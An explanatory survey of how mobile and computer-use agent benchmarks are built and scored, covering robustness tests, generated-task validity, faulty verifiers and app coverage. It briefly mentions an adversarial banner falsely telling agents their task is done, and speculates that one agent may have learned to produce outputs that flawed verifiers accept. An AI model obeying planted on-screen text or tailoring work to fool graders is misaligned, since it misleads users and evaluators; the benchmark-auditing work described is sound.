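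The developers of many leading agents keep their training data secret, so outsiders can judge only roughly whether training carries over to new tasks, for example by comparing scores on a second benchmark. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, UI-Venus-1.5-8B scored 73.7% on AndroidWorld and 17.1% on the part of MobileWorld that uses only the graphical interface. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more general model, scored 60.3% and 51.3%. UI-Venus may have been trained on tasks like AndroidWorld's, or small models may struggle with MobileWorld's longer tasks. MobileAgent-v3.5-8B, which is the same size, scored 71.6% and 33.3%, so size can't be the whole explanation.

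## What happens when the screen, the data or the app changes?

An agent that can put any name or number into a form may still fail if the form looks different. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests this with six small, custom-written browser apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. Text files define each app's colours, fonts and contents, so a researcher can change the appearance or the stored data without changing the task.

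The study compared the default version of its six apps with seven others, each of which changed all six apps at once. Three changed the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read handwriting font. The other four changed the content by translating it into German or by adding long descriptions, misleading descriptions or adversarial text, such as a banner saying that the task was already complete.

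The fifteen tasks are easy, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list or saving a place on the map. The verifier compares the complete final state of the apps with the target state, so an agent that adds the milk but also deletes another item fails. Ullrich and colleagues tested seven agents in more than 10,000 runs. The table gives the average success rate of six of these agents over all fifteen tasks.

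| Agent | Default version | Worst version | Best version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (handwriting font) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (handwriting font) |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% (German, adversarial text) | 29% (black and white) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% (German) | 23% (misleading descriptions) |
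| LLaVA-1.6 | 2% | 0% (three of the content changes) | 4% (black and white) |

The two strongest agents' success rates changed little between versions, while those of some weaker agents fell sharply. Ullrich and colleagues' best-known figure is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 63% to 4%, but this excludes the tasks that Kimi-VL did not complete in any version, apparently eight of the fifteen. Over all the tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. By either measure, Kimi-VL succeeded less than a tenth as often in its worst version as in its best.

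These drops are too large to be due to chance. Kimi-VL opened the named app in 93% of runs in the default version and in none in German. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in 93% of runs with the default theme and in none with the dark theme.

UI-TARS can nevertheless cope with dark screens at a lower resolution. In a separate comparison, switching from the default theme to the dark one reduced its success rate only from 63% to 61% at 1280 by 720, but from 69% to 6% at 1920 by 1080. The failure came from combining the dark theme with the higher resolution, so a test that varied only one of them could easily have missed it.

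Changes in content had odder effects. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app irrelevant to its task in 3% of default runs, but in 40% to 45% of runs with long descriptions or adversarial text. Yet its success rate rose with both. Part of the rise came from the task of opening a named app, where its success rate went from 6% by default to 90% with long descriptions. Perhaps the extra text made the model more likely to open apps, which is usually a mistake but helped in this task.

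A stable success rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because the agent may be failing every time. In a further test covering ten settings with popular fonts, colours and languages, GPT-4o added items to the to-do list in every run when it received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots, but failed in every run when it received only screenshots.

### One task with a very wide range

Ullrich and colleagues also report that Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at forwarding a message, such as sending Charlie the latest one from Bob, ranged from 75% in German to 20% with the dark theme. The range is wider in their full results, which include a 100% success rate with long descriptions.

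These percentages probably come from very few runs. The rate in the default version was 22.2%, which is most likely two successes out of nine, and 75% could be three out of four. If Claude had a 40% chance of success in every version and made five attempts in each, the best and worst of the eight versions would typically differ by about 60 points through luck alone. Claude's results also varied more on this task than on any of the other fourteen, and choosing a task for that reason tends to select one where luck exaggerated the differences. Claude's average over all fifteen tasks, which ranged from 69% to 82%, is a better guide.

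### Spread within one version and across versions

Most benchmarks offer only one version of each app, and Ullrich and colleagues wanted to know how much variation such a test misses. They scored each run 1 or 0 and calculated the standard deviation of the scores for a task in two ways: within a single version, and over the runs from all the versions together. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If each version has the same number of runs, the two are related by

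overall variance = average variance within a version + variance of the versions' success rates

Two imaginary agents, each of which passes half of its runs, show the difference:

| Agent | Spread within a version | Overall spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a 50% chance in every version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always passes in four versions, never in the other four | 0 | 0.5 |

Anyone who tested the second agent in only one version would conclude that it was completely reliable or completely useless.

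For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the overall spread was more than twice the spread within a version. Taken at face value, this means differences between versions account for over three-quarters of the variance.

However, this comparison exaggerates an agent's sensitivity to the version when each version has few runs, and Ullrich and colleagues used three random seeds per task when they compared versions. An agent with a 10% chance of success in every version will fail all three runs in 73% of versions, so the spread within those versions will be zero. Its average spread within a version will be about 0.16 and its overall spread about 0.28, even though the version makes no difference. Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL fail most of their runs, so this probably explains some of their apparent sensitivity.

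### Changing one axis at a time

OpenApps compares the effects of changing appearance and content, but keeps its instructions fixed. DigiWorld, the benchmark from *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also varies the task's parameters, so the Meta researchers could put all four axes of variation on the same scale.

For each axis, they compared matched pairs, as they did for the parameters. A pair for the theme might be sending $50 to Alice in light mode and in dark mode, with everything else unchanged. If *p̂*₁ and *p̂*₂ are the measured success rates of the two configurations, and *P* is the set of all such pairs, the mean absolute difference is

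(1/|*P*|) Σ |*p̂*₁ − *p̂*₂|

The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference. If dark mode raised success by 20 points in half of the pairs and lowered it by 20 in the other half, the result would be 0.20, although dark mode made no difference on average. A developer can therefore use the measure to see how unstable an agent is, but not which theme suits it better.

These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

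| Axis | Average over 15 apps | Range across apps | Apps where parameters mattered more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | .186 | .083 to .346 | – |
| Stored data | .171 | .073 to .300 | 11 of 15 |
| Theme | .161 | .051 to .308 | 14 of 15 |
| Starting screen | .144 | .061 to .246 | 14 of 15 |

The researchers didn't subtract sampling noise from any of these averages. If the true success rate is *p* and each measured rate comes from *n* runs, the expected difference from noise alone is roughly

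2 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (π*n*) )

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, noise alone would give about 0.13, which is nearly as large as the averages in the table. With three runs, it would give about 0.31, which is larger than any of them.

The number of runs per configuration is unclear. The paper describes 20 in the main experiment, but three in the appendix that uses the same data to set up a simulation. Other figures suggest even fewer. The three main models had about 23,000 runs in total on about 19,500 configurations, or little more than one each. About 68% of the configurations had a success rate of 0% and about 32% had 100%, so almost none had mixed results, although several runs per configuration should have produced some.

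If most configurations had only one run, a figure of .186 means the result changed in 18.6% of the pairs. An agent with a 10% or 90% chance of passing each test would produce a figure of .18 by chance alone.

The Meta researchers estimate that, once noise is removed, the success rates of different configurations of a template have a standard deviation of about 0.05. This estimate is also uncertain because it assumes three runs per configuration, but it suggests that the real effects are much smaller than those in the table.

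The ranking of the four axes may be more trustworthy than the sizes of their effects, because noise should inflate all four by similar amounts. Changing the parameters had a larger measured effect than changing the theme in 14 of the 15 apps, and so did changing the starting screen. Splits this uneven would be very unlikely if the axes mattered equally. The order of stored data and theme is unclear, because one had the larger effect in eight apps and the other in seven.

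DigiWorld uses ready-made data profiles, but a real phone reflects years of one person's messages, contacts and habits, and the differences between users persist when the agent restarts. Earlier robustness studies concentrated on artificial or temporary changes, so *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) proposes testing the same task across apps filled with different users' records.

### The same goal in another app

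A new theme or a longer contact list leaves the buttons and menus largely unchanged, but switching to another app can change all of them. Tran and colleagues switched apps in their benchmark, AnyAppBench, which they released in September 2026.

The benchmark has ten categories, such as contacts, calendars, maps and file managers. In each category, Tran and colleagues took the app that AndroidWorld uses (two apps for notes) and added two to five others that do the same job. They also prepared ten templates per category and paired each app with all ten templates in its category. This gives 52 apps, 100 templates and 520 pairs.

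Each app has its own verifier for each template, because one clock app may store an alarm in a database while another only shows it on the screen. Both verifiers check that an alarm for the right time exists and is switched on.

One possible reason for the eleven agents' drop from 38.7% to 27.3% is that developers had tuned some of them on AndroidWorld's tasks. To check this, Tran and colleagues compared results on the 48 templates whose goals come from AndroidWorld with results on the 52 they had added, such as forwarding a message thread or adding a world clock. The comparison adds two agents that each use one model to plan and another to locate things on the screen.

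| Templates | AndroidWorld's apps | Other apps | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited from AndroidWorld | 46.0% | 32.7% | 13.3 |
| Newly written | 45.2% | 31.4% | 13.8 |

If practice on AndroidWorld's tasks had caused most of the gap, the inherited templates should have shown a larger drop. They didn't, so memorising templates can't be the main cause of the average agent's gap. But both rows use the same AndroidWorld apps, so the comparison doesn't rule out familiarity with the apps as a cause.

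### Which apps produce the gap

All 13 agents did worse in the new apps with both groups of templates. However, every agent faced the same eleven original apps, so if a few of those happen to be easy, every agent will show a drop.

Tran and colleagues publish results for each app from five small agents, with 4 to 8 billion weights each. Averaging the apps within each category gives these success rates:

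| Category | AndroidWorld's app | Other apps | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts | 48% | 13% | −35 |
| Clock | 79% | 49% | −30 |
| Finance | 34% | 19% | −15 |
| Calendar | 37% | 23% | −13 |
| Text messages | 59% | 48% | −11 |
| To-do lists | 18% | 8% | −10 |
| File manager | 35% | 29% | −6 |
| Music | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| Maps | 26% | 32% | +6 |
| Notes (two original apps) | 17% | 36% | +19 |

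The average change is −10 points, but it varies widely by category. The two largest drops are in contacts and clocks, where the original apps are Google's own. Without those two categories, the average drop would be about 4 points. Google's apps come with many phones, so the agents may have seen them often in training. The apps may also be well designed and clearly labelled.

The paper is also inconsistent about which clock app belongs to AndroidWorld. The scores treat it as Google Clock, but in the paper's list of apps it is a different one, called Clock. If the list is right, the average drop for these five agents is about 5 points, not 10. A gap that depends so much on one app is hard to generalise from, at least for agents of this size.

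### Would a list of steps help?

An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know what steps the task involves, or because it knows them but can't find the right controls. Tran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by giving the five small agents a list of sub-goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each list from the instruction without seeing the app, so the list couldn't include the names or positions of particular buttons. Each template's list was the same for all its apps.

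| Categories | Matched pairs of runs | Without the list | With the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text messages, files, maps, contacts, clock | 2,285 | 37.8% | 40.9% |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendar | 2,880 | 18.3% | 14.8% |

Over all ten categories, the list turned 402 failures into successes and 431 successes into failures, so its net effect was close to zero. It also didn't reliably narrow the gap between AndroidWorld's apps and the others. In the first group of categories, the gap grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, although the uncertainty range includes no change. In the second group, the gap shrank by about 3.5 points, but only because success fell more in AndroidWorld's apps than in the others.

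Tran and colleagues conclude that agents don't know where things are in an unfamiliar interface. In one example consistent with this, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts, but in an app called Right Contact it entered the name and number and never saved the contact or marked it as a favourite.

The experiment alone can't establish this conclusion. A list that must suit every app leaves out any step that only one of them needs, so an agent might still have lacked a workable plan. Some lists may also have been wrong or distracting. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell by 10.7 points in the second group of categories, while none of the other four agents lost more than about 3 points.

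Tran and colleagues also had two AI models label the cause of each failed run in the first group of categories, for example as bad planning or trouble finding the right control. The models chose the same label for only 26% of the failures, barely more than chance. One labelled most of the failures as planning problems, while the other labelled most of them as trouble with the interface.

### Familiar apps or easier apps?

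The gap could exist because agents know AndroidWorld's apps better, or because the other apps are harder for anyone. The clearest evidence for familiarity comes from one agent. *UI-Voyager* (2026) describes how its developers trained it on more than 7,000 task instances from AndroidWorld, starting from the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL. AnyAppBench doesn't include that starting model, but it does include the 8-billion-weight version. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the training added:

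| Templates | Apps | UI-Voyager-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroidWorld's | AndroidWorld's | 53.9% | 20.7% | 33.2 |
| AndroidWorld's | Other | 28.6% | 17.7% | 10.9 |
| New | AndroidWorld's | 23.2% | 21.4% | 1.8 |
| New | Other | 19.1% | 15.7% | 3.4 |

UI-Voyager's advantage is large only when both the goal and the app are familiar. About a third of it remains when the same goals are set in new apps. Practice in AndroidWorld's apps seems to have barely helped it with other tasks in those apps. UI-Voyager lost 25.3 points on the inherited templates but only 4.1 on the new ones, and familiarity probably explains most of the larger drop.

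Other agents show a different pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.0 points lower in the other apps on the inherited templates, and 20.1 points lower even on the new templates, which AndroidWorld never contained. It might know Google's apps and other popular ones from its general training, or the other apps might be harder. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of most of these agents is unknown, so a "new" app is only one that AndroidWorld doesn't use, and an agent may still have trained in it.

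Difficulty clearly plays some part, because success rates vary so much among the new apps. The five small agents succeeded in 35% of runs in one of the new contacts apps, 3% in another and none in a third. AndroidWorld uses none of these apps, so practice on AndroidWorld can't explain the differences. Tran and colleagues' selection method may also have made the new set harder. They compared candidates on features such as menu depth and required gestures, and dropped apps that closely resembled each other. This gives a good range of designs, but probably includes more unusual ones than a typical user would meet.

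Before including a pair, Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete the task in that app with the same six basic actions as the agents, such as tapping, swiping and typing. This check rules out impossible tasks as a cause of lower scores in the new apps. But it doesn't show that the apps are equally easy. A pair would pass whether the person finished in ten seconds or spent five minutes searching for a hidden menu, and Tran and colleagues give no completion times or success rates for people.

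This omission matters more because each template has one step limit for all its apps, which leaves an agent less room for mistakes in an app that needs more taps. Someone checking whether a task is possible can take as many taps as they like.

Timing people who had never used any of the apps would measure difficulty independently of what an agent has seen. Researchers could also train two copies of the same agent, one in AndroidWorld's apps and one in the others, and test both copies in both sets. Both copies should do worse in the other apps if those apps are simply harder, but each should do better in the apps it trained on if familiarity is what matters.

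## How are generated tasks kept solvable and correctly graded?

Tran and colleagues had people check each of their 520 combinations of task and app. People cannot check every instance from a generator that produces new ones with every seed, and some combinations of random values produce a task that is broken before the agent starts. The table shows how four kinds of fault would change two agents' success rates if each fault affected one instance in ten. The strong agent passes 90% of valid instances and the weak agent passes 20%.

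| Fault | Example | Strong agent | Weak agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 90% | 20% |
| Impossible | Send $500 from a wallet that holds $120 | 81% | 18% |
| Incoherent | Text a contact who isn't on the phone | 81% | 18% |
| Already complete | Turn on Bluetooth when it is already on | 91% | 28% |
| Two right answers | Text Bob when the phone has two Bobs | 85.5% | 19% |

The valid instances give the strong agent 0.9 × 90% = 81 points in every faulty case. Impossible instances add nothing. Instances that are already complete add the full 10 points if the agent changes nothing. For the last row, the table assumes that half the time the agent picks the Bob the verifier checks for, which adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 90% = 4.5 points.

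Incoherent tasks are less predictable than the table suggests. If the instruction is to delete Alice's contact and the phone has no such contact, a verifier that only checks that the contact is absent will pass an agent that does nothing.

Impossible tasks lower the strong agent's score more than the weak agent's, while tasks that are already complete at the start raise the weak agent's score more. Together, they shrink the measured gap between the agents from 70 points to 63. More runs reduce random error but cannot correct this bias.

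A task that starts out complete isn't always a mistake. Some AndroidWorld templates ask the agent to confirm a setting, such as Wi-Fi being on. If the setting is already correct, the agent should check it and then stop, but Rawles and colleagues found that agents sometimes struggled even with these tasks. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) left them out because it checked for success after every step, which would have passed them immediately.

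### DigiWorld's three checks

AndroidWorld avoids many invalid instances by building the initial state around the task, and it uses exclusion conditions to protect the answers to questions. DigiWorld instead combines each task with ready-made data profiles, so its designers need to know which profiles suit which task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes automatic checks of these pairings for coherence, feasibility and triviality.

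In a hypothetical example, the setup for the instance "Send $200 to Bob" in the payment app could also add an old $15 payment from Bob, so that the history contains a payment similar to the target.

The coherence check makes the added data fit the profile. For example, an added $15 payment needs an owner and a date, and the task's author writes both as placeholders. The software replaces {{current_user_id}} with the ID of the profile's user, and {{middle_transaction_time}} with a time halfway through the existing transactions. With a fixed ID, the payment might belong to someone who doesn't exist in that profile. The verifier looks up details such as the user's account number or PIN in the same way, so it checks against the right data.

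The feasibility check then tests whether the profile contains what the task needs. It has four types of constraint:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EntityExists | At least a given number of records | Bob is among the contacts |
| DataVolume | At least a given number of records that meet several conditions | The user has two completed transactions |
| Balance | A number that reaches a threshold | The wallet holds at least $200 |
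| MaxCount | No more than a given number of records | The user has fewer than three saved addresses, so there is room for another |

The software also derives some constraints from the placeholders. In the smart-home app, {{first_room_id}} only makes sense if a room exists, so the software adds an EntityExists constraint for a room. Similarly, the placeholder for the middle of the transaction history presumably requires at least one transaction.

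For the triviality check, the software runs the verifier before any agent has acted. If the verifier passes the untouched app, the software removes that combination. Here is how five imaginary profiles would fare with the $200 payment:

| Profile | Wallet | Bob in contacts | Earlier payments | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,000 | Yes | Several, but not $200 to Bob | Kept |
| B | $120 | Yes | Several, but not $200 to Bob | Removed by Balance |
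| C | $500 | No | Several | Removed by EntityExists |
| D | $600 | Yes | None | Removed by the derived constraint |
| E | $900 | Yes | One of $200 to Bob | Removed as already complete |

Profile B would work for "Send $50 to Bob", so DigiWorld keeps a separate list of compatible profiles for each instance. Profile E's result depends on the verifier. If the verifier counted only payments made after the task started, the old payment wouldn't matter and Profile E could stay.

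The payment app also has a placeholder, {{safe_amount}}, which always gives an amount below the wallet balance. This avoids discarding profiles, but the amount can change with the profile, which makes their effects harder to study separately.

None of the three checks is designed to find tasks with two right answers. EntityExists requires only one match, so a profile with two Bobs passes. The checks also don't show that the task can be completed through the app's screens. For example, the wallet could hold $200 while the send button is broken. WorkArena does test this, using programs that solve each task. Running the verifier on an untouched app tests only whether it rejects a run in which the agent does nothing, not whether it rejects other wrong outcomes.

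### How people checked AndroidWorld

Rawles and colleagues had six volunteers with good programming skills check the 116 tasks for bugs. The volunteers divided the tasks equally, about 19 each, and also rated each task's difficulty and length. They found more than 30 bugs, which the researchers then fixed.

This kind of check should catch a fault that affects every instance of a template, but it can easily miss one that depends on the parameter values. If one instance in 20 is broken, a person who tries one at random has a 5% chance of seeing the problem and would need to try 59 to raise that chance to 95%.

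Reviewers also found incompatible parameter values and barely used parameters in the question tasks that a language model drafted. For instance, a draft might set an event's start and end times separately and put the end first. Some questions were vague and could easily have two right answers. Faults were more common with more complex records, but Rawles and colleagues still found that correcting a draft could be quicker than writing a task from scratch.

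Two software engineers did the tasks on the emulator, with one attempt per task, to provide a measure of human performance. They scored 80.0%. Most of their errors were misreadings or small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension, and the rest came from unfamiliar apps.

This 80.0%, often quoted as the human baseline, is the average first-attempt score of two engineers who didn't know all the apps. Someone who used those apps every day might do much better, and people can fail a valid task by misreading its instruction. The score is therefore a poor estimate of the ceiling, which is the share of instances that some sequence of actions can pass.

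Favreau and colleagues provide better evidence about the highest achievable score. Over three seeds, the improved version of their agent passed each of AndroidWorld's 116 templates at least once, as graded by the benchmark's unmodified verifiers. At least one instance of each template was therefore passable, although the agent had up to an hour per task and wasn't held to the usual step limit.

Their results also include an ambiguous task. A calendar template asks for the first event after a given time, and the agent can pass only if it counts an event that starts exactly then. Favreau and colleagues told their agent to include items exactly at a limit unless the instruction said "strictly". This rule is reasonable, but an equally capable agent with the opposite rule would fail. Tasks like this partly measure whether an agent, or its developer, knows which reading of the instructions the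 benchmark grades as correct.

### Thirteen disputed templates

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, argue that 13 of AndroidWorld's templates have faults that make failure a poor sign of an agent's ability. They divide them into three groups:

| Complaint | Templates |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier is too strict or the task is badly generated | Copy expenses from a note; merge notes; add a header to a note; delete recipes with a given ingredient |
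| The app or emulator hangs | Create one video playlist; create two video playlists; delete a file |
| The task takes too many steps | Delete duplicate recipes (two versions); add a map marker; record a map track; add up a playlist's length; add up the distance for one sport |

The expense task is the clearest case of a verifier rejecting correct work. The setup writes the expenses into a file and adds "Reimbursable." to the end of each description, but the verifier checks for descriptions without it, so an agent that copies the file exactly will fail. In the note-merging task, the app adds ".md" or ".txt" to the new file's name, but the verifier checks for the name without the extension.

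Wang and colleagues report that the recipe task's generator sometimes picks an ingredient that no recipe in the app contains, such as black garlic. They list the task with the overly strict verifiers, but a more lenient verifier wouldn't fix the incoherent instruction.

The six tasks in the last group seem hard but valid. To delete duplicate recipes, the agent may have to open five recipes with the same name, one at a time, and compare their directions, which is tedious but possible for a person. Wang and colleagues say that the map tasks require panning across the whole map because the search misses small places. But the agent that Gu and colleagues trained added a marker by searching for the coordinates, so at least some instances don't require panning.

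The scores show that the 13 disputed templates aren't all impossible. Wang and colleagues' agent scored 76.7% on the full benchmark (89 of 116 tasks) and 84.5% without the disputed templates (87 of 103), so it must have passed two of the 13. K2-Agent also scored 76.7% on the full benchmark, but it scored 86.4% on the reduced set (89 of 103), so it passed none of the 13. Removing the disputed templates therefore turns a tie into a two-task lead for K2-Agent.

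If the expense verifier rejects a faithful copy, it is puzzling that Favreau and colleagues' agent passed that template. One possible explanation is that they gave it special rules for file names with an ending and for records copied from a named file. The expense and note-merging verifiers seem to be wrong in these situations, so the agent may have learned to produce the output they accept. Whether apps hang might depend on the computer or the type of phone. Favreau and colleagues used two kinds of emulator as well as real phones.

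### Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work

A verifier can make two kinds of error, and they push the success rate in opposite directions. If an agent really completes a share *s* of its runs, the verifier rejects a share *a* of the correct ones, and it accepts a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

measured success rate = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

If a grader rejects 5% of successful attempts and accepts 5% of failed ones, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 23%. Wrong rejections matter more as agents improve because there are more successful attempts to reject.

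A second audit of AndroidWorld, in *ScopeAct*, found five templates whose verifiers reject correct results. Two of them, the expense and note-merging tasks, are also on Wang and colleagues' list. A third is the audio recording task with the doubled file ending. The other two involve maximum screen brightness. The phone's settings show 100% for any stored value from 249 to 255, but the verifier accepts only 255, so an agent can drag the slider until the screen shows 100% and still fail. This might be why the early version of the Minitap agent passed the brightness task with one seed and failed it with another.

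Correcting these five verifiers changed between 0 and 12 of each agent's 348 results, which moved scores by at most 3.4 percentage points. Some laboratories make such corrections before scoring. The audit covered only correct work that the verifiers had rejected, so its corrections could only raise scores.

Audits of other benchmarks have found similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failures examined on five benchmarks were not the agent's fault. The verifier had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of the failures, and the task itself was broken in 4.7% (the total differs because of rounding). The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% for the total. Rejection of acceptable work was most common on WebArena, where verifiers compare answers with stored text, at 21.7% of failures. Broken tasks accounted for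 the same percentage on AssistantBench, which uses the live web, with causes such as dead search engines and tests designed to block bots.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* reports that two researchers independently looked for correct work among the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that the grading scripts had rejected on OSWorld-Verified. One found 37 cases and the other 35, with 34 in common. In one case, the agent was told to add a column to a spreadsheet but not where. It used column D, which was also correct, but the script checked only column C.

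The same audit found no wrong work among the accepted runs, but it covered only the mistakes that real agents happened to make, so it doesn't show that the scripts are hard to fool. *Veritas* (2026) describes a tougher test, in which a language model reads a verifier's code and writes wrong answers that the verifier might accept and correct answers that it might reject. The researchers count a fault only if they can demonstrate it by running the real verifier. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult tasks for AI agents, 27 of the 82 verifiers they examined accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to a correct solution with one part removed.

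These figures count verifiers with at least one fault, whereas the other audits count individual runs, so they don't measure how often agents benefit from the faults. Neither benchmark tests GUI agents specifically, but AndroidWorld's verifiers could have similar gaps, and its sample check for deleting a file apparently does.

Making a verifier more lenient can also introduce new errors. Wang and colleagues complain that the verifier for adding a note header requires an exact match, including line breaks. But Rawles and colleagues print an instruction that appears to come from this template and explicitly calls for a blank line before the existing text. A verifier that ignored all line breaks would accept a note without that blank line.

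A loose check can miss text in the wrong place, as a similar AndroidWorld task in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) shows. The agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note but put it below a reminder to water the plants. AndroidWorld's verifier correctly failed the run. Two systems that used language models to judge the run passed it because they found the right words on the screen and wrongly reported that the words were on the first line.

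## How much of computer use do the templates cover?

Even if every task is solvable and every verifier is correct, a success rate only measures performance on the kinds of task in the suite. *MobileWeave* (2026) describes AndroidWorld as the most widely used benchmark for mobile GUI agents. AndroidWorld generates what Rawles and colleagues call "millions of unique task goals and conditions" from just 116 templates in 20 apps.

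### Instances, templates and procedures

The number of instances is a poor measure of coverage. If the text-message template draws seven digits of the phone number at random, it can generate ten million instances with the same message, all of which need the same taps.

A better measure would be the number of distinct procedures. Two instances need the same procedure if an agent can complete both with the same kinds of step, changing only the text it enters or how often it repeats a step. The number of templates is only a rough guide, because some templates contain several procedures, such as the note-editing template with its three kinds of edit, and others share one. Four AndroidWorld templates have the instruction "Delete the following recipes from Broccoli app", and three others have identical instructions to remove duplicate recipes. Another twelve only require the agent to turn Wi-Fi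 or Bluetooth on or off, or to move the brightness slider to one end.

Merging the templates whose instructions differ only in their slots leaves about 100 different requests. Some of these still overlap. For example, "What events do I have {date}" and "Do I have any events {date}" both require the titles of the events on that date. The number of procedures depends on how finely one divides them, so there is no exact count.

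### Which 38 templates never change?

Gu and colleagues don't name the 38 templates that gave them the same instance for every seed, but "Take one photo", "Take one video" and "Run the stopwatch" are obvious candidates.

In Rawles and colleagues' printed list, 39 of the 116 instructions have no slots, almost the same number as Gu and colleagues left out. The two sets appear to be largely the same templates, judging by the five apps that Gu and colleagues held out for testing. In four of those apps, the number of templates they kept equals the number with slots. In the recipe app they kept eight, but the list shows only seven with slots. The eighth may be the one about recipes "that take 10 mins to prepare", if the printed time is just an example value. In that case, only 38 instructions would have no slots.

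If this is right, the 38 templates have fixed instructions, but the content of some still varies. The instruction "Add the recipes from recipes.jpg" never changes, but a new seed can put different recipes in the image. About 20 of the 39 involve content that can change in this way. This could explain why Favreau and colleagues counted only 24 templates without fresh instances. The number that never vary is probably closer to 20 than to 38.

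### How often do random seeds miss a case?

Suppose that a share *q* of a template's instances needs a special step, such as scrolling to a hidden expense category. The probability that *n* random seeds all miss this case is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share of instances with the special step | Chance that three seeds all miss it | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in three | 30% | 8 |
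| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

If each of 20 templates had one case that made up 10% of its instances, a test with three seeds would include only five or six of those cases on average, and a test with three other seeds would include a different set.

Researchers can avoid missing cases by including each one deliberately. The note template has three kinds of edit, so three chosen instances are enough to cover them. If the generator picks each kind equally often, three random seeds cover all three kinds only 22% of the time, and it takes 11 seeds to have a 95% chance of covering them all.

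However, selecting instances deliberately changes what the average measures. Suppose an agent passes 95% of ordinary instances and none of the special ones, which make up 10% of what the generator produces. Its true success rate on the template is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, but a test with equal numbers of both kinds would give 47.5%. To recover the true rate, researchers have to measure each kind separately and weight the results by how often the generator produces that kind.

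Even the correct weights describe only how often the generator produces each value. If it picks all expense categories equally often, it probably picks "Food" less often than a real user would.

Researchers also have to know about a case before they can include it, whereas random draws can turn up cases that nobody planned for. Neither method covers a case that the generator can't produce. The text-message template has slots for one number and one message, so no seed will produce a task that involves attaching a photo or writing to a group.

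### How Rawles and colleagues chose the apps

Rawles and colleagues looked for apps in popular categories, preferably with over a million downloads. They made exceptions for less popular apps with typical designs, such as Simple Calendar Pro, which resembles Google Calendar. The rule that apps must work without a login and keep their data on the phone excludes most apps people use for shopping, banking, social media and ordering taxis.

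The templates are also unevenly distributed across apps, with about half belonging to the calendar, settings, recipe and main note-taking apps. The recipe app has 13 templates and the Chrome browser has three, so recipes count more than four times as much as the browser towards the success rate. By contrast, 62 of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a desktop benchmark, require a browser, while most specialised programs appear in only one to three tasks each.

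Rawles and colleagues defend their choice of open-source apps by arguing that these are often harder to use than popular ones, which tend to have more shortcuts and more polished interfaces. In one of their examples, an agent kept looking for a button to delete all notes at once. The app had no such button, and the agent never tried deleting the notes one by one.

This may be true of some apps, but Tran and colleagues found that agents did worse on average in other apps of the same kinds, so AndroidWorld's apps don't seem unusually hard for agents. More importantly, a difficult recipe app doesn't test whether an agent can compare products in a shop or stop before making a payment. Covering such tasks requires using commercial apps or imitating them.

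### AndroidDaily: real apps without access to their data

Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *AndroidDaily*. They used download rankings and user statistics to choose 94 commercial apps, then wrote 350 tasks, with more tasks for the most-used apps. For example, the video editor CapCut appears in 31 tasks. Some instructions are precise, such as ordering a luxury car from one place to another, while others are as vague as "play something funny".

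Outsiders can't read these apps' internal data, so a verifier like AndroidWorld's won't work. Instead, an AI model compares the screenshots from each run with written guidelines for the task. The guidelines cover what the agent must do, how good its output must be, and what it must avoid, such as completing a purchase that the user only wanted to preview.

Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the twelve models tested, completed 62.0% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 58.6%, partly because it took about 30 seconds per step and often ran out of time on long tasks. Slow models also had trouble with screens that changed while they were deciding. In one run, the agent chose a cinema from a list, but an AI-generated answer appeared and pushed the list down before the agent tapped, so it opened the wrong item. AndroidWorld is unlikely to test this because its apps are offline.

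The main drawback is less reliable grading. Sui and colleagues compared the automatic judge with careful human labels on 879 runs, which it matched 87.4% of the time. The judge wrongly passed 86 runs and wrongly failed 25. It therefore counted 274 successes (31%), compared with 213 (24%) in the human labels. When they replaced the judge's underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4o, the judge passed 469 of the same runs (53%).

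AndroidDaily also gives up the ability to generate fresh task instances and repeat runs exactly. Each model attempted each task once, on a real phone, while a person watched in case something interrupted the run. Sui and colleagues controlled the app versions and accounts, but commercial apps can still change their content and layout, so they describe the scores as a "snapshot at evaluation time".

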